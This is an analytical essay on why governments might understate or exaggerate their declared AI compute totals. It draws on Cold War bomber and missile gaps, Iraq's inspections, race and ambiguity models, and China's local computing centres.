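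Coe and Vaynman find this problem in disarmament talks between the world wars, when Britain resisted inspections because they would have revealed its military weaknesses. They also find it in Iraq, which had suspended its weapons of mass destruction programmes by 1996 but still obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it believed the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. A state that refuses to open its data centres could likewise have fewer chips than its rivals think, or could have declared them all.

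How far the argument applies to compute depends on what the state discloses. A national total contains no addresses, but Coe and Vaynman warn that even voluntary reports can allow inferences the state didn't intend. If a state declares 2 million H100-equivalents and a rival knows of sites that could hold 1.5 million, the rival learns to look for more sites. A list of sites also gives the rival addresses, though it will already know the biggest sites. The list is most useful to an attacker if it includes small, unmarked sites or shows which known buildings matter most.

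In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) are optimistic about this trade-off for projects to build superintelligence. They expect such a project to need enormous data centres that foreign satellites could already see, so satellite monitoring would expose nothing new. They also suggest keeping military computing separate from the clusters that train the largest models, so that inspecting one wouldn't expose the other.

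A national compute total covers far more than those few sites. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) argues that inspections must be more intrusive when a technology's civilian and military uses look alike, and that they reveal more when the technology is common in both armies and civilian life. Katzke and Futerman apply this framework to general-purpose AI, which has both problems, and they think arms control for AI as a whole is unlikely to succeed. A state may therefore be able to publish an honest national total safely, but letting inspectors verify it could be dangerous because of what they would learn.

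### The threat of sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect states to attack a rival's AI project if it threatens to give that rival dominance over them. They call the resulting standoff mutual assured AI malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Rivals would start by spying on the project. They might then secretly corrupt its training, openly attack its cooling systems or power supply, and finally bomb the data centre. Hendrycks and his co-authors think the standoff exists by default, without a treaty, and that governments should maintain it deliberately.

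Under this standoff, a state can expect an attack if any rival believes its project is too dangerous, so its leader has a reason to understate its compute. Suppose the state holds 5 million H100-equivalents and knows only that the most its rival will tolerate is between 4 and 6 million, with every amount equally likely. If the rival believes its declarations, declaring 5 million carries a 50% risk of sabotage, and declaring 4.5 million a 25% risk. States just over a treaty limit would declare the limit itself, but here nobody outside the rival's government knows the limit. A nervous leader might keep lowering the declared figure until it reached 4 million, where the risk would be zero.

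The proposal also gives the leading state a reason to be open. Hendrycks and his co-authors want rivals to attack only destabilising projects and leave ordinary AI services alone, so a state can protect most of its data centres by showing what they do. They also think the threat of sabotage gives rivals leverage to demand inspections. They estimate that hiding a large data centre underground could take three to five times as long as building a normal one and bring a project's cost to several hundred billion dollars. Even rumours of such a site could make rivals fear a bid for dominance.

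Understatement could also weaken the standoff. According to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), stability would require each side to see enough of the other's projects and be able to sabotage them. A rival that knows the declarations are false might strike on suspicion, or fail to notice a real bid for dominance.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that AI projects could become very resistant to covert sabotage and cyberattacks, leaving missiles as the only credible threat. The leading state would then have even more reason to hide its compute, because a frightened rival would have no effective response short of an act of war.

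### Races with hidden capability

A rival that discovers it is far behind might give up instead of attacking. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) model a race between states to deploy a powerful and dangerous military technology. Each state chooses how much safety to sacrifice for performance, and an accident harms them all. The researchers compare races in which no state knows any state's capability, each state knows only its own, or every state knows everyone's.

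Races are usually more dangerous when they are more decisive, meaning that a small lead in performance brings a much better chance of winning. Publishing capabilities can reduce the danger if states learn they are far apart, because they then compete less, but it can increase the danger if they learn they are close, because they then sacrifice more safety to win. Overall, public information is safer than private information unless the race is highly decisive.

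In the model, a state close to its rival has the best reason to hide its capability, and a clear leader should publish. But states in the model cannot lie about what they have. If a leader with 5 million H100-equivalents declares 3 million, and its rival holds 2.8 million, the rival will think the race is close. The leader will have created the situation in which both sides are most tempted to neglect safety.

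Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race*, find a similar danger near parity. In their model, two states choose whether to race towards superintelligence or pause, and racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. The temptation to cut corners is greatest when the states are evenly matched. Uncertainty about whether anyone can build superintelligence makes a pause easier to sustain, but hiding chips does little to increase that uncertainty.

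People may also respond to falling behind differently from the states in Emery-Xu and colleagues' model. In an experimental game, falling behind drove unsafe development (*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, 2026). This is weak evidence about governments, but it is a reason to doubt that honestly declaring a large total would calm a trailing rival.

Secrecy also makes it harder to stop a race. In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), firms facing a high enough risk of disaster want to stop if their rivals do. When they cannot reliably see whether the others have stopped, the race becomes a war of attrition, in which each waits for the others to quit. A state that has hidden chips in the past would struggle to persuade a rival that it had paused.

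### Why the leaders keep quiet

AI companies already face a version of this problem when they publish safety warnings. In *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, Ding (2026) models a laboratory with verifiable evidence of a dangerous capability. A warning helps defenders protect themselves, but it also suggests to a competitor that the laboratory is advanced, and the competitor may speed up. Advanced laboratories have the most to lose from this, so they withhold more of their findings.

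Suppose that 60% of dangerous findings come from advanced laboratories, and that a competitor speeds up only if it sees at least a 40% chance that a warning came from one. If the competitor speeds up, an advanced laboratory loses 3 and any other laboratory loses 1. A laboratory that publishes gains 2 but also loses an amount that varies evenly between 0 and 10. With these invented numbers, Ding's formulas predict that advanced laboratories publish 7% of their findings and the others 16%, while the competitor speeds up after 43% of warnings. Doubling the benefit of publishing, perhaps with a subsidy, doubles all three percentages. The competitor still sees a 40% chance that a warning came from an advanced laboratory, so an observer who looked only at who was publishing would not notice that the competitor was speeding up more often.

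Ding gives the example of OpenAI, which reported that it began work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere. That was a contest between researchers, but governments could react to compute totals in the same way. If they did, the states with the most valuable leads would be the least willing to declare voluntarily. The effect reverses if the lead is too large to overcome, as in Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, because the news then discourages the competitor.

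### Reassurance without hiding

A state with enough compute to alarm its rivals could try to persuade them that it won't misuse that compute. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) explore how the United States might do this. They doubt that AI would necessarily give the United States a decisive advantage, but think that adversaries who expected one might take extreme preventive action. They want the United States to show that it would not use powerful AI to threaten other countries' survival, for example by making public promises that would be embarrassing to break.

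Such promises are hard to believe. A government with overwhelming power might gain far more from breaking its word than it would lose in reputation, and its successors might not share its aims. Patell and Guest think reassurance is more feasible if adversaries are unsure whether the United States will ever have such power, because a modest increase in trust may then be enough to prevent an attack.

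A government could preserve that uncertainty by understating its compute, but if caught, it would lose some of the trust that its promises depend on. The United States would also struggle to hide its strength by declaring only government chips. Patell and Guest cite research showing that Chinese military researchers treated Google DeepMind's capabilities as an extension of American state power. Chinese planners who thought the same way about compute would add the companies' chips to the US government's total.

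### When a rival finds the hidden chips

An understatement may alarm a rival more than the truth would have. Suppose a state holds 5 million H100-equivalents but declares 4.5 million, and a rival's spies find 250,000 of the undeclared chips. If the rival thinks its spies find about a fifth of what others hide, it will infer that the state hid 1.25 million and holds 5.75 million in total, which is 750,000 too high. It will also wonder what the hidden chips are for, and will more naturally suspect a weapons programme than a civilian use.

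Iraq is the clearest example of how concealment can backfire. Before the 1991 Gulf War it hid the extent of its nuclear programme, and for years afterwards it hid most of its biological weapons programme, until Saddam's son-in-law defected. After that, Coe and Vaynman explain, a lack of evidence couldn't reassure American analysts, because they knew how good Iraq was at hiding things. In 2002 the analysts wrongly concluded, almost entirely on presumption, that the weapons programmes were continuing, and the United States invaded the following year. Iraq's obstruction of inspectors also contributed to the analysts' mistake.

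China's secrecy in 1950 worked better on the battlefield because it had to last only until the attack. A state hiding a cluster for one ninety-day training run would also need secrecy only for a short time, but a state that understated its national total would have to keep the secret for years and repeat the lie in every new declaration.

The risk may still be worth taking if discovery is unlikely. If a rival's reaction would do a state 2 units of harm after an honest total, 6 after a discovered lie, and none after an undiscovered lie, lying does less expected harm than honesty as long as the chance of discovery is below one in three.

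### When concealment could pay

Rivals have little reason to fear a large total unless they think compute matters militarily, even if they are wrong. A secret reserve of chips is worth keeping only if compute does matter militarily. *Superintelligence Strategy* cites analyses that found a correlation of over 95% between the compute used for a model and its performance on standard benchmarks. High benchmark scores don't guarantee military strength, however, because a country could lead in compute without having the weapons or trained forces to exploit it.

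Concealment also requires that large sites stay unnoticed, which seems unlikely. Satellites can see the buildings, and Katzke and Futerman also point to the traces a superintelligence project would leave in energy use, supply chains and researchers' activity. With their servers and cooling, 500,000 H100s would draw roughly 700 megawatts, as much as a large power-station unit produces. Small clusters are easier to hide but also less alarming to rivals, unless engineers learn to train leading models across many of them.

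A state can lie more easily about what a data center contains than about the building itself. Satellite photographs can show the size of a hall and its cooling equipment, but a hall with enough power for 100,000 accelerators might contain only 60,000. If inspectors couldn't go inside, a government could fill the hall and keep declaring 60,000. If anyone found out, it could blame the discrepancy on late paperwork.

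## Inflating to deter: the bomber gap and the missile gap

A weak state that expects a stronger rival to attack or bully it may have reason to claim weapons it doesn't have, in the hope that the rival becomes more careful. Hitler did this in the mid-1930s. According to Mihalka (1982), in *Soviet Strategic Deception, 1955-1981*, exaggerated figures for German forces helped to keep other countries from intervening while Germany was still rearming. By the late 1930s the same figures were also pushing Britain to rearm, so the Germans began claiming that their programme only just kept pace with Britain's.

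The best-known cases are two American scares of the Cold War, the bomber gap and the missile gap. Many American officials, politicians and journalists believed that the Soviet Union was overtaking the United States, first in long-range bombers and then in long-range missiles. They were badly wrong both times. Both scares began with flypasts and speeches by Soviet leaders rather than formal declarations, and American analysts estimated the numbers of bombers and missiles.

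### Bombers over Moscow

The Soviet Union showed one Bison, NATO's name for its new four-engine jet bomber, at the May Day parade of 1954. In April 1955, Western observers saw as many as ten flying together at rehearsals for the next parade. The National Security Archive's *NSC Briefing* (1955), a paper prepared for President Eisenhower's National Security Council, records that the US Air Force inferred from this sighting that at least seventeen existed, and therefore that production had probably started in August 1954, about a year earlier than analysts had thought. On the new schedule, Soviet factories would have built 55 Bisons by the end of 1955 and 247 by the end of 1957, when they would be making 13 a month.

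Three more years at that rate would add 468 bombers, for a total of 715 by the end of 1960. The famous American forecast of 1955 was not much higher, at nearly 800 Soviet heavy bombers by 1960, according to The Strategy Bridge's *National Styles, Strategic Empathy, and Cold War Nuclear Strategy* (2022).

The flypast usually blamed for the bomber gap took place in July 1955, on Soviet Aviation Day. In the popular version, ten Bisons flew past the reviewing stand, circled back out of sight and returned with eight more, so that 18 aircraft looked like 28. Mihalka, citing Horelick and Rush's *Strategic Power and Soviet Foreign Policy* (1965), reports 29 aircraft in three flights and adds that, by later estimates, only ten were operational. He calls the display an old trick but doesn't mention aircraft circling back. In Arms Control Wonk's account (2012), the same ten bombers passed the stand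 six times. A historical study therefore supports the claim that the display exaggerated the fleet, but the popular figure of 18 is uncertain. The alarm had also started three months earlier, over ten real bombers.

Soviet leaders then seem to have reconsidered. When General Nathan Twining, the head of the US Air Force, visited in 1956, his hosts flew three Bisons and four Bears, another type of heavy bomber, and showed him an obsolescent engine factory. Marshal Zhukov, the defence minister, said that more bombers were in production but that the Soviets didn't want to boast. Mihalka thinks the hosts designed the visit to bring American estimates down. He can't say whether they were correcting a mistake or whether policy had changed since Nikita Khrushchev won the struggle to succeed Stalin.

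According to the usual story, which is doubtful, an American U-2 spy plane photographed 30 Bisons at an airfield near Leningrad in July 1956, and analysts multiplied the 30 by the number of Soviet bomber bases, not knowing that this was the entire fleet. Ten such bases would have meant 300 bombers. The story relies heavily on the pilot's later recollections, in which he seems to have named the wrong base, and according to other accounts, that month's flights found no Bisons at the main bomber bases. The forecasts also show no obvious jump. In November 1957 US intelligence expected 150 to 250 bombers by 1958 and more than 600 by the mid-1960s, which was slower growth than it had predicted in 1955.

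Evidence from the factories and further U-2 flights ended the scare. In early 1960 the US intelligence agencies' joint National Intelligence Estimate, *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack Through Mid-1964*, put the Soviet heavy bomber force at 135 for the middle of that year, about a sixth of the 1955 forecast. Sources often put the total number of Bisons built at 93, but published totals differ and don't always make clear whether they include an improved model. The original model had a range of about 8,000 kilometres, too short to bomb the United States and return. Most Bisons ended up as tankers or maritime patrol aircraft.

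### Khrushchev's missiles

The missile gap began with a real achievement. In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested the R-7, the first intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), which could carry a nuclear warhead to another continent. In October an R-7 rocket launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite.

Khrushchev then started to talk about production. *Soviet Propaganda Treatment of the USSR's Strategic Rocket Capability* (1959), by the Foreign Broadcast Information Service, an American agency that monitored foreign media, lists his statements in order. In November 1957 he spoke of "production" of ICBMs, and a year later he said it had been "successfully set up". In January 1959 he said the Soviet Union had "organized" serial production, and in February he said it had "mastered" it. By then the official Soviet translators had begun to render the Russian word for "serial" as "volume",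 which suggests a larger number of missiles.

He never gave a number, and what he said about production may have been true. A Soviet engineer visiting the United States explained that serial production was a stage between building prototypes and mass production. Soviet media didn't report the engineer's explanation. The R-7 also launched satellites, so a factory could have been making it in series while the army had hardly any. A true statement about a few dozen rockets could lead listeners to imagine hundreds of missiles ready to fire.

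Khrushchev went further in November 1959, saying that the Soviet Union had stockpiled enough rockets and warheads to wipe any attacker off the face of the earth. After CIA director Allen Dulles gave his own figures, a Soviet statement compared the exercise to "counting crows on the fence".

Horelick and Rush, who studied the period for RAND, treat all this as an attempt to get political benefits from strategic weapons, and contrast what Soviet leaders threatened to do with what they could do. Following them, Mihalka argues that Khrushchev wanted an ambitious foreign policy but had far too little military power to back it. At first, Soviet spokesmen claimed only that the United States had lost its old advantage and that Soviet forces were no less capable than American ones. Money was probably another motive. A CIA study found that Moscow almost never tried to match the United States weapon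 for weapon, partly because its resources were strained, and that it used deceptive claims about missiles to make up some of the difference.

Mihalka argues that Khrushchev's claims were plainly about missiles of intercontinental range, and the statements on production support him. He is replying to some authors' more innocent reading, that Khrushchev was simply boasting about medium-range missiles aimed at Europe. The Soviet Union really was deploying those missiles quickly. By September 1961 it had about 250 to 300 launchers for them, according to the National Intelligence Estimate, *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961).

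### How analysts arrived at 200 missiles

The early 1960 estimate forecast that the Soviet Union would have 140 to 200 ICBMs on launchers by mid-1961, although nobody had seen one deployed. The analysts began with what Soviet planners might want, and calculated that 400 to 500 missiles would give the Soviet Union a very good chance of severely damaging American bomber bases and unprotected missile sites. The analysts saw no sign of the crash programme this would have required, so they settled on a smaller force that could still deter the United States or strike first in an emergency.

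Another method was to estimate production from a factory's capacity. *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack*, a CIA estimate from June 1961, put one large plant's capacity at 10 to 15 missiles a month after a buildup of about 18 months. If production began in early 1959 and rose steadily, the plant would have made about 90 to 135 missiles by the middle of 1960 and another 120 to 180 over the next year. The total, 210 to 315, is close to the 200 to 300 in the estimate. But the analysts had not been able to identify the plant.

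In August 1960 the agencies' National Intelligence Estimate, *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid-1965*, replaced a single forecast with three possible programmes, which would produce 200, 400 or 700 launchers by mid-1963. The Army and Navy favoured the lowest, the CIA's director the middle one and the Air Force the highest. They all had the same evidence, which included no confirmed operational sites. The Army's intelligence chief correctly argued that the failure to find any was itself important evidence, and that setting it aside led to "unrealistic over-estimation".

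| Date of estimate | CIA or majority view, mid-1961 | Air Force view, mid-1961 | CIA or majority view, mid-1963 | Air Force view, mid-1963 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 1960 | 140–200 | 185 | 350–450 | 640 |
| August 1960 | between 50 and 200 | about 200 | 400 | 700 |
| September 1961 | 10–25 (in September) | about 50 | 75–125 | about 250 |

By 1961 the United States had much better evidence of how many missiles the Soviet Union had. Bird and Bird write in *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, a CIA collection on the missile gap, that the first successful Corona spy satellite, in August 1960, brought back more usable photography of the Soviet Union than all 24 U-2 flights had. In the spring of 1961 Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel spying for the West, reported that Khrushchev was bluffing and had only a very small number of ICBMs. By September satellite photographs had ruled out many of the suspected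 missile sites.

Even the new estimate was too high. Day's *Of myths and missiles* puts the true number at four, which fits the dates of the launch pads for mid-1961. The R-7 needed an enormous pad served by a railway. The Soviet Union had two in service at Plesetsk by April 1960 and added two more there on 15 July 1961, according to RussianSpaceWeb. With the two pads at the test range in Kazakhstan, that makes four in mid-1961 and six by September. FAS (the Federation of American Scientists) also gives six as the final total. The forecast from early 1960 was therefore 35 to 50 times too high for a date only a year and a half away.

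### Bluff, error and self-interest

Bird and Bird attribute the missile gap to Soviet secrecy, poor intelligence collection, biased analysis, deceptive Soviet announcements and the real success of the Soviet tests. The documents allow only a rough estimate of how much each contributed.

Soviet boasts influenced the CIA's estimates. In early 1959 the agency's missile analysts asked for a study of Moscow's rocket claims, and in June they accepted as fact that the Soviet Union had begun mass production. The factory calculation depends heavily on when production began. If it had started in early 1960, the plant would have only just reached full speed by mid-1961 and made 90 to 135 missiles, less than half as many.

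The bigger mistake was to assume that the Soviet army would deploy what a factory could build. The September 1961 estimate concluded that in about 1958 Soviet leaders had decided to deploy only a few of their first ICBMs, which were powerful but very cumbersome, and to work on a better design. Khrushchev's speeches hid this decision, but the Americans knew how bulky the missile was, so the speeches weren't the reason they overlooked it.

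Soviet secrecy made the mistake hard to correct. To show that there were only a few launch pads, the Americans had to photograph nearly everywhere else that pads could be. While large parts of the Soviet Union remained unseen, Air Force generals could say that the missiles were there. Eisenhower also stopped the U-2 flights for diplomatic reasons for sixteen months at the height of the controversy.

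The Air Force stood to gain most from a large Soviet force, since it would operate most of the bombers and missiles that the United States bought in response. Its forecasts were the highest, and it was the slowest to lower them. But the Army and Navy competed with the Air Force for money, so their low forecasts also served their interests. And in early 1960 the State Department, which bought no missiles, also expected a number near the top of the 140 to 200 range. The Air Force's figure for mid-1961 was 185, well within what everyone else thought possible. Self-interest explains the Air Force's forecasts for later years, and its reluctance to lower them in 1961, better than it explains the original error.

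Politicians spread the highest numbers. John F. Kennedy made the missile gap an issue in the 1960 presidential campaign, and historians long supposed that he didn't know of the evidence against it. Day shows that Dulles briefed him on Soviet missiles that July. But the agencies still disagreed, so Kennedy could reasonably believe the Air Force.

This barely reduces the Soviet Union's responsibility for the bluff, but it suggests that a government can do very little and still lead a rival to greatly overestimate its forces, if the rival is frightened, badly informed and full of people who benefit from a high estimate. The Bison scare is an even clearer example, since the Soviets contributed at most a few minutes of flying.

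### What Moscow gained and lost

Goldhamer, a RAND researcher, judged the deception highly successful because it convinced much of the world, including many Americans, that the Soviet Union was stronger than the United States when it was actually weaker. It also saved money for a while, because the Soviet Union could wait for a better missile without looking helpless.

There is less evidence that the United States did anything differently out of fear. The obvious test is Berlin, where in November 1958, as his claims about production were growing, Khrushchev gave the Western powers six months to accept his terms for a German peace treaty. NATO refused, and the deadline passed without consequences. The boasts may have helped to deter an American attack, though there is little sign that Washington was about to launch one, and the Soviet Union had real bombers and submarines that could have retaliated.

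The size of the exaggeration may even have worked against deterrence. Ten missiles that might each destroy a city are a strong reason not to start a war. In September 1961, the intelligence agencies called 10 to 25 launchers a grave threat to American cities but only a limited one to American nuclear forces. But two hundred missiles might destroy the bombers on the ground and leave the United States unable to hit back. A country that believes it faces this threat has an urgent reason to build more weapons, disperse them and keep them on alert.

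The United States built more weapons. Bird and Bird write that after the Soviet launches of 1957 it started or accelerated about a dozen strategic weapons programmes at once. It also built almost 750 B-52 bombers. "We were building things we didn't need to build," President Lyndon Johnson told an audience in 1967, referring to the time before satellites showed how few missiles the Soviets had.

Khrushchev's share of the blame for this is debatable. Sputnik would have frightened Americans even if he had said nothing. Robert McNamara, who became defence secretary in January 1961, later explained that he had expanded the missile force because the Soviet Union was capable of building many more missiles, even though it had few at the time. By that account, the expansion continued after the gap had disappeared. Still, Khrushchev's boasts gave the Americans reason to believe that Soviet factories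 could build those missiles.

American officials hesitated to expose Khrushchev. According to Weapons and Warfare, a military history site, they worried that a humiliated Soviet Union would rush to catch up, and that an announcement would reveal how good American intelligence was. But in October 1961 Roswell Gilpatric, McNamara's deputy, said publicly that the United States was far ahead. The Soviet defence minister, Rodion Malinovsky, accused Washington of preparing a surprise attack. By January he was arguing that the two sides were equal, and cited Kennedy as his authority.

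Later that year Khrushchev sent medium-range missiles to Cuba, within range of the United States. Mihalka sees this as an attempt to quickly acquire the strength Khrushchev had been claiming. Khrushchev also wanted to protect Cuba from invasion, so the exposure of his bluff can't be the whole explanation. He had to withdraw the missiles, and the Soviet Union then started building the ICBM force he had claimed to have. By 1970 it had more than 1,400 ICBM launchers. The bluff had postponed that expense by a few years, but it had also led the United States to build a much larger force, which the Soviet Union then had to catch up with.

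### Doubt as a substitute for weapons

Khrushchev combined boasting with secrecy, and secrecy alone can sometimes deter. The economists Sandeep Baliga and Tomas Sjöström modelled this in *Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation* (2008). In their model, a large country decides whether to attack a small country that may have acquired dangerous weapons and can refuse inspections. Their main result is that ambiguity can replace weapons, because a country already protected by doubt about its weapons has less reason to acquire them. The large country may therefore benefit from the ambiguity too.

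A much simpler version with invented numbers shows how this works. The large country gains 2 by attacking an unarmed country and loses 8 by attacking an armed one. The small country loses 8 if it is attacked while unarmed and 3 if it is attacked while armed. The price of weapons is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10, and only the small country knows it.

If inspectors always reveal the truth, the large country attacks whenever they find no weapons. The small country arms if weapons cost less than 8, so it arms 80% of the time.

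Without inspections, the large country prefers to attack only if it thinks the chance of meeting weapons is below 20%, and it is indifferent at exactly 20%. In equilibrium it attacks 40% of the time, so weapons save the small country 2 on average, which is 40% of the difference between losing 8 and losing 3. The small country therefore arms only if weapons cost less than 2. This happens 20% of the time, which keeps the large country indifferent.

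| | With inspections | Without inspections |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the small country arms | 80% | 20% |
| Chance of an attack | 20% | 40% |
| Small country's average loss | 4.8 | 3.0 |

The small country does better when nobody can inspect it. The large country does too, provided that living beside an armed neighbour lowers its payoff by more than about 0.7 even in peacetime. But attacks are twice as common without inspection, at least with these numbers.

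The theory fits part of the Soviet case. For about two years, doubt about Soviet missiles served as a deterrent in place of actual missiles, and the army deployed a handful of R-7s instead of hundreds. But the large country in the model can only attack or hold back, while the United States could also build more weapons and photograph the Soviet Union without its permission. The American buildup made the ambiguity harmful to the Soviet Union, and the photographs eventually ended it. The model better suits a weak state facing a possible invasion, and the usual example is Iraq before 2003, with its unresolved weapons declarations.

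A government could use compute in the same way. If it refused to say whether it had a large military cluster, a rival might behave as though the cluster existed, and the government might not need to build one. This would work only while the rival cared about such a cluster and couldn't find out whether there was one.

### Would an inflated compute total deter anyone?

An ICBM on its launcher could destroy a city within about half an hour of the order to fire. A warehouse of accelerators can't do anything comparable. Before the accelerators can do harm, someone has to train a model on them, the model has to be good at something dangerous, and someone has to use it. A state that claims to own 5 million H100-equivalents is therefore claiming industrial capacity, like steelworks, more than weapons.

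The gap narrows if the chips are already running capable models. A state could switch them from serving customers to finding flaws in a rival's computer networks within hours, and more chips would let it run more copies. A large total might then deter cyberattacks, or at least suggest that retaliation would be extensive. But the rival would also want to know how good the models were, which it couldn't learn from the total. If the state has released its models, the rival can try them.

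Chips are also poor weapons for retaliation because they may not survive a first strike. The Soviet Union could hide missiles in submarines, but large data centres can't be hidden that way. A state that exaggerates its compute draws attention to a target without gaining any means of retaliating. If a rival is already considering sabotage, the exaggeration may lead it to act sooner.

Inflation could still discourage a competitor from racing. The model by Emery-Xu and colleagues described earlier implies that states compete less hard when they learn that they are far apart. A state that has 2.5 million H100-equivalents, and whose rival has 2 million, might therefore declare 6 million in the hope that the rival will stop trying to catch up. The American reaction to Sputnik suggests that this could backfire. The United States was rich and thought it was behind, so it spent heavily for years and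 ended up well ahead.

A false claim of 6 million would also be much easier to test than Khrushchev's claims were. The state would need to explain where it got the chips and how it powered them. With their servers and cooling, the extra 3.5 million H100s would draw roughly 5 gigawatts, about as much as five large nuclear reactors produce. It would be safer for a minister to say vaguely that the country had "mastered" volume production of accelerators, so that foreign analysts had to estimate the number themselves.

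### Who gains from a rival's imaginary chips

As in the 1950s, some of the people who talk about a rival's strength benefit if it looks strong. An American AI company that wants quicker permits for power stations, public money or lighter regulation has a better case if China seems close behind. So does a defence agency that wants its own data centres. Chinese companies and ministries can make the same argument about the United States, though American totals are so large that there is hardly any need to exaggerate them.

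Export controls complicate this because each side of the debate benefits from exaggerating a different source of China's chips. Nvidia wants to sell more to China, so it benefits if smuggling looks rare and if Huawei's output looks large enough to suggest that the controls are failing. Officials who want stricter enforcement benefit if smuggling looks common and Huawei looks weak. Adding Nvidia's figure for Huawei's output to the officials' figure for smuggling would therefore give a total that neither side believes.

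Alexandr Wang, who claimed without evidence that DeepSeek had about 50,000 H100s, had an interest in the matter because he ran an American company that did business with the US military. But SemiAnalysis gave a similar total, which suggests that he may have been roughly right about the number of chips, if not their type. The Air Force also had an interest when it made its forecast for mid-1961, and that forecast wasn't an outlier. A number from an interested party can still be useful, but the interest is a reason to ask where the number came from and whether anyone with the opposite interest agrees.

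### Could analysts repeat the mistake?

Analysts today know far more about chips than their predecessors knew about Soviet missiles, which had no published sales figures. Nvidia reports its sales every quarter, a few manufacturers make nearly all advanced chips, and commercial satellites photograph data centres under construction. This limits how wrong an estimate can be. Even for smuggled chips, which sellers try hardest to hide, the top of Epoch AI's range is only about five and a half times the bottom, whereas the missile forecast was wrong by a factor of at least 35.

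Analysts who can't count a country's domestically made AI chips may estimate the number from its factories' capacity, as the CIA did. Suppose a plant can process 5,000 silicon wafers a month and each wafer has room for 60 AI chips. On paper, it could make 3.6 million chips a year. If only 30% of them work, the number falls to 1.08 million. If the plant also uses half its capacity for phone processors, or can't get enough of the fast memory that AI chips need, output could be 500,000 or less. Analysts could reasonably make any of these assumptions, so their estimates could differ by a factor of seven.

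The story of the 30 Bisons, whether or not it happened as told, illustrates another risk. An analyst who gets a good look inside one Chinese data centre may assume that the others are just as full, but the site that owners show to visitors or journalists write about is likely to be the best-equipped one. Adding the Nvidia chips that companies planned for China's western deserts to the national stock would repeat the error of treating what Soviet factories could build as what the army had.

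Satellite images reveal less about what is inside a data centre than they did about Soviet missiles. The R-7 missile needed a railway, fuel stores and a massive concrete structure, so forest without them was evidence that no R-7s were there. A data centre may look finished from above while its racks are half empty. Server numbers can also change faster, because a company can fill a finished hall in weeks, while the Soviets took one to two years to build a launch site.

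For these reasons, an error like the missile gap is unlikely for a whole country's compute but quite possible for one category of it, such as military clusters or the output of a new chip factory. Those categories would also worry a rival most. Analysts who remember the missile gap could also make the opposite mistake and underestimate a rival. In 1974 the American strategist Albert Wohlstetter accused the CIA of having systematically underestimated Soviet missile deployments during the years when the Soviet Union was building the force that Khrushchev had pretended to have.

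## Inflating for prestige, investment and subsidies

A government may also exaggerate its compute to groups that pose no military threat, such as AI companies deciding where to open a laboratory and researchers choosing between job offers. Both want plenty of chips to rent, and attracting them adds to v, the benefit of declaring more in the earlier model. A national total can also be too high even if the country's leaders don't want it to be, because the officials and companies who supply the numbers may inflate them to win promotions and subsidies.

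### Money, talent and standing

China's growth figures suggest what a government can gain by looking strong. According to *The Strategic Logic of China's Economic Data* (2025), by the research firm Rhodium Group, official growth of about 5% a year hides a severe slowdown. Beijing keeps reporting that figure partly because a growing market attracts foreign capital and gives Chinese savers less reason to move their money abroad. Foreign companies that expect to sell more in China also lobby their own governments against tariffs and export controls. Rhodium has criticised Chinese statistics for years, and its own growth estimates are rough. But it points out that Chinese officials have been cutting interest rates and approving emergency spending, which they would be unlikely to do if the economy were meeting its targets.

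Compute may now serve the same purpose. Rhodium noticed that by 2025 Chinese officials seldom compared their GDP growth with America's and instead talked about electric vehicles, robots and DeepSeek's models.

Investors can check some claims about compute more easily than a rival's military can. A company that wants to rent 10,000 chips will soon find out whether they exist, so a state trying to attract investment can exaggerate its plans more safely than its present capacity. In May 2025, developers announced a 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi, in the United Arab Emirates, and said they expected to open the first 200 megawatts in 2026. By the figures in Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, the full campus would equal about a sixth of the AI data-centre capacity that existed worldwide at the start of 2026. Even if the developers kept to their schedule, the country could truthfully announce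 a campus with 25 times the capacity then operating there.

The gap is similar across Europe. Europe 2031 projects that the continent will have about 2 gigawatts by the end of 2026 and almost 21 by 2031, but warns that companies may never build some of the sites they have announced.

Announcing planned data centres carries almost no penalty, because nobody can show the announcement was false until the completion date has passed, and by then the developers can blame the electricity grid for the delay. The announcement may even come true if investors believe it and pay for the buildings. It inflates a state's declared compute only if a ministry counts the planned gigawatts in its present total.

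Measuring compute in gigawatts also makes countries with inefficient chips look stronger. Europe 2031 puts China's share of the world's AI compute at about 11.5% in gigawatts but only about 5% in H100-equivalents. A Chinese official who wanted to impress investors could more than double the country's apparent share by reporting it in gigawatts, without altering the underlying data.

### Small exaggerations that add up

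Suppose data-centre operators overstate their compute by 5%, and county, city and provincial officials each add another 5% before passing the number on. The national total will be about 22% too high, although nobody has exaggerated by more than 5%.

Honest mistakes mostly cancel out in a national total. If 300 cities each hold 10,000 H100-equivalents and each is wrong by 1,000 in a random direction, the national total of 3 million will typically be off by about 17,000, or 0.6%. If every city instead adds 1,000, the total will be 300,000 too high. Watson, Pang and Pauly (2001), in *The Marine Fisheries of China*, used this argument to explain the country's suspiciously smooth growth in fish catches. They thought many local officials had made small upward adjustments for the same reason, without instruction from Beijing.

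A government may be unable to correct such errors. Rhodium doubts that China's leaders have a second, accurate set of economic accounts, so they probably know that growth is slower than reported but not by how much. A ministry that adds up inflated compute reports would be in the same position.

### China's local computing centres

According to *全国500座智算中心* (2026), a commentary published by the Chinese business news site Huxiu, China's leaders want the country to have enough compute of its own, and local officials have to show their superiors that they are helping. A computing centre is ideal for this because officials can report its price and number of racks and hold an opening ceremony. Superiors judge local officials by investment, racks and peak speed, while companies care about how many hours the chips work and what each answer from a model costs. By June 2026 China had more than 500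 AI computing centres in operation and nearly 400 more planned or under construction. One county in Shandong had planned a centre costing 1.5 billion yuan, or about $200 million.

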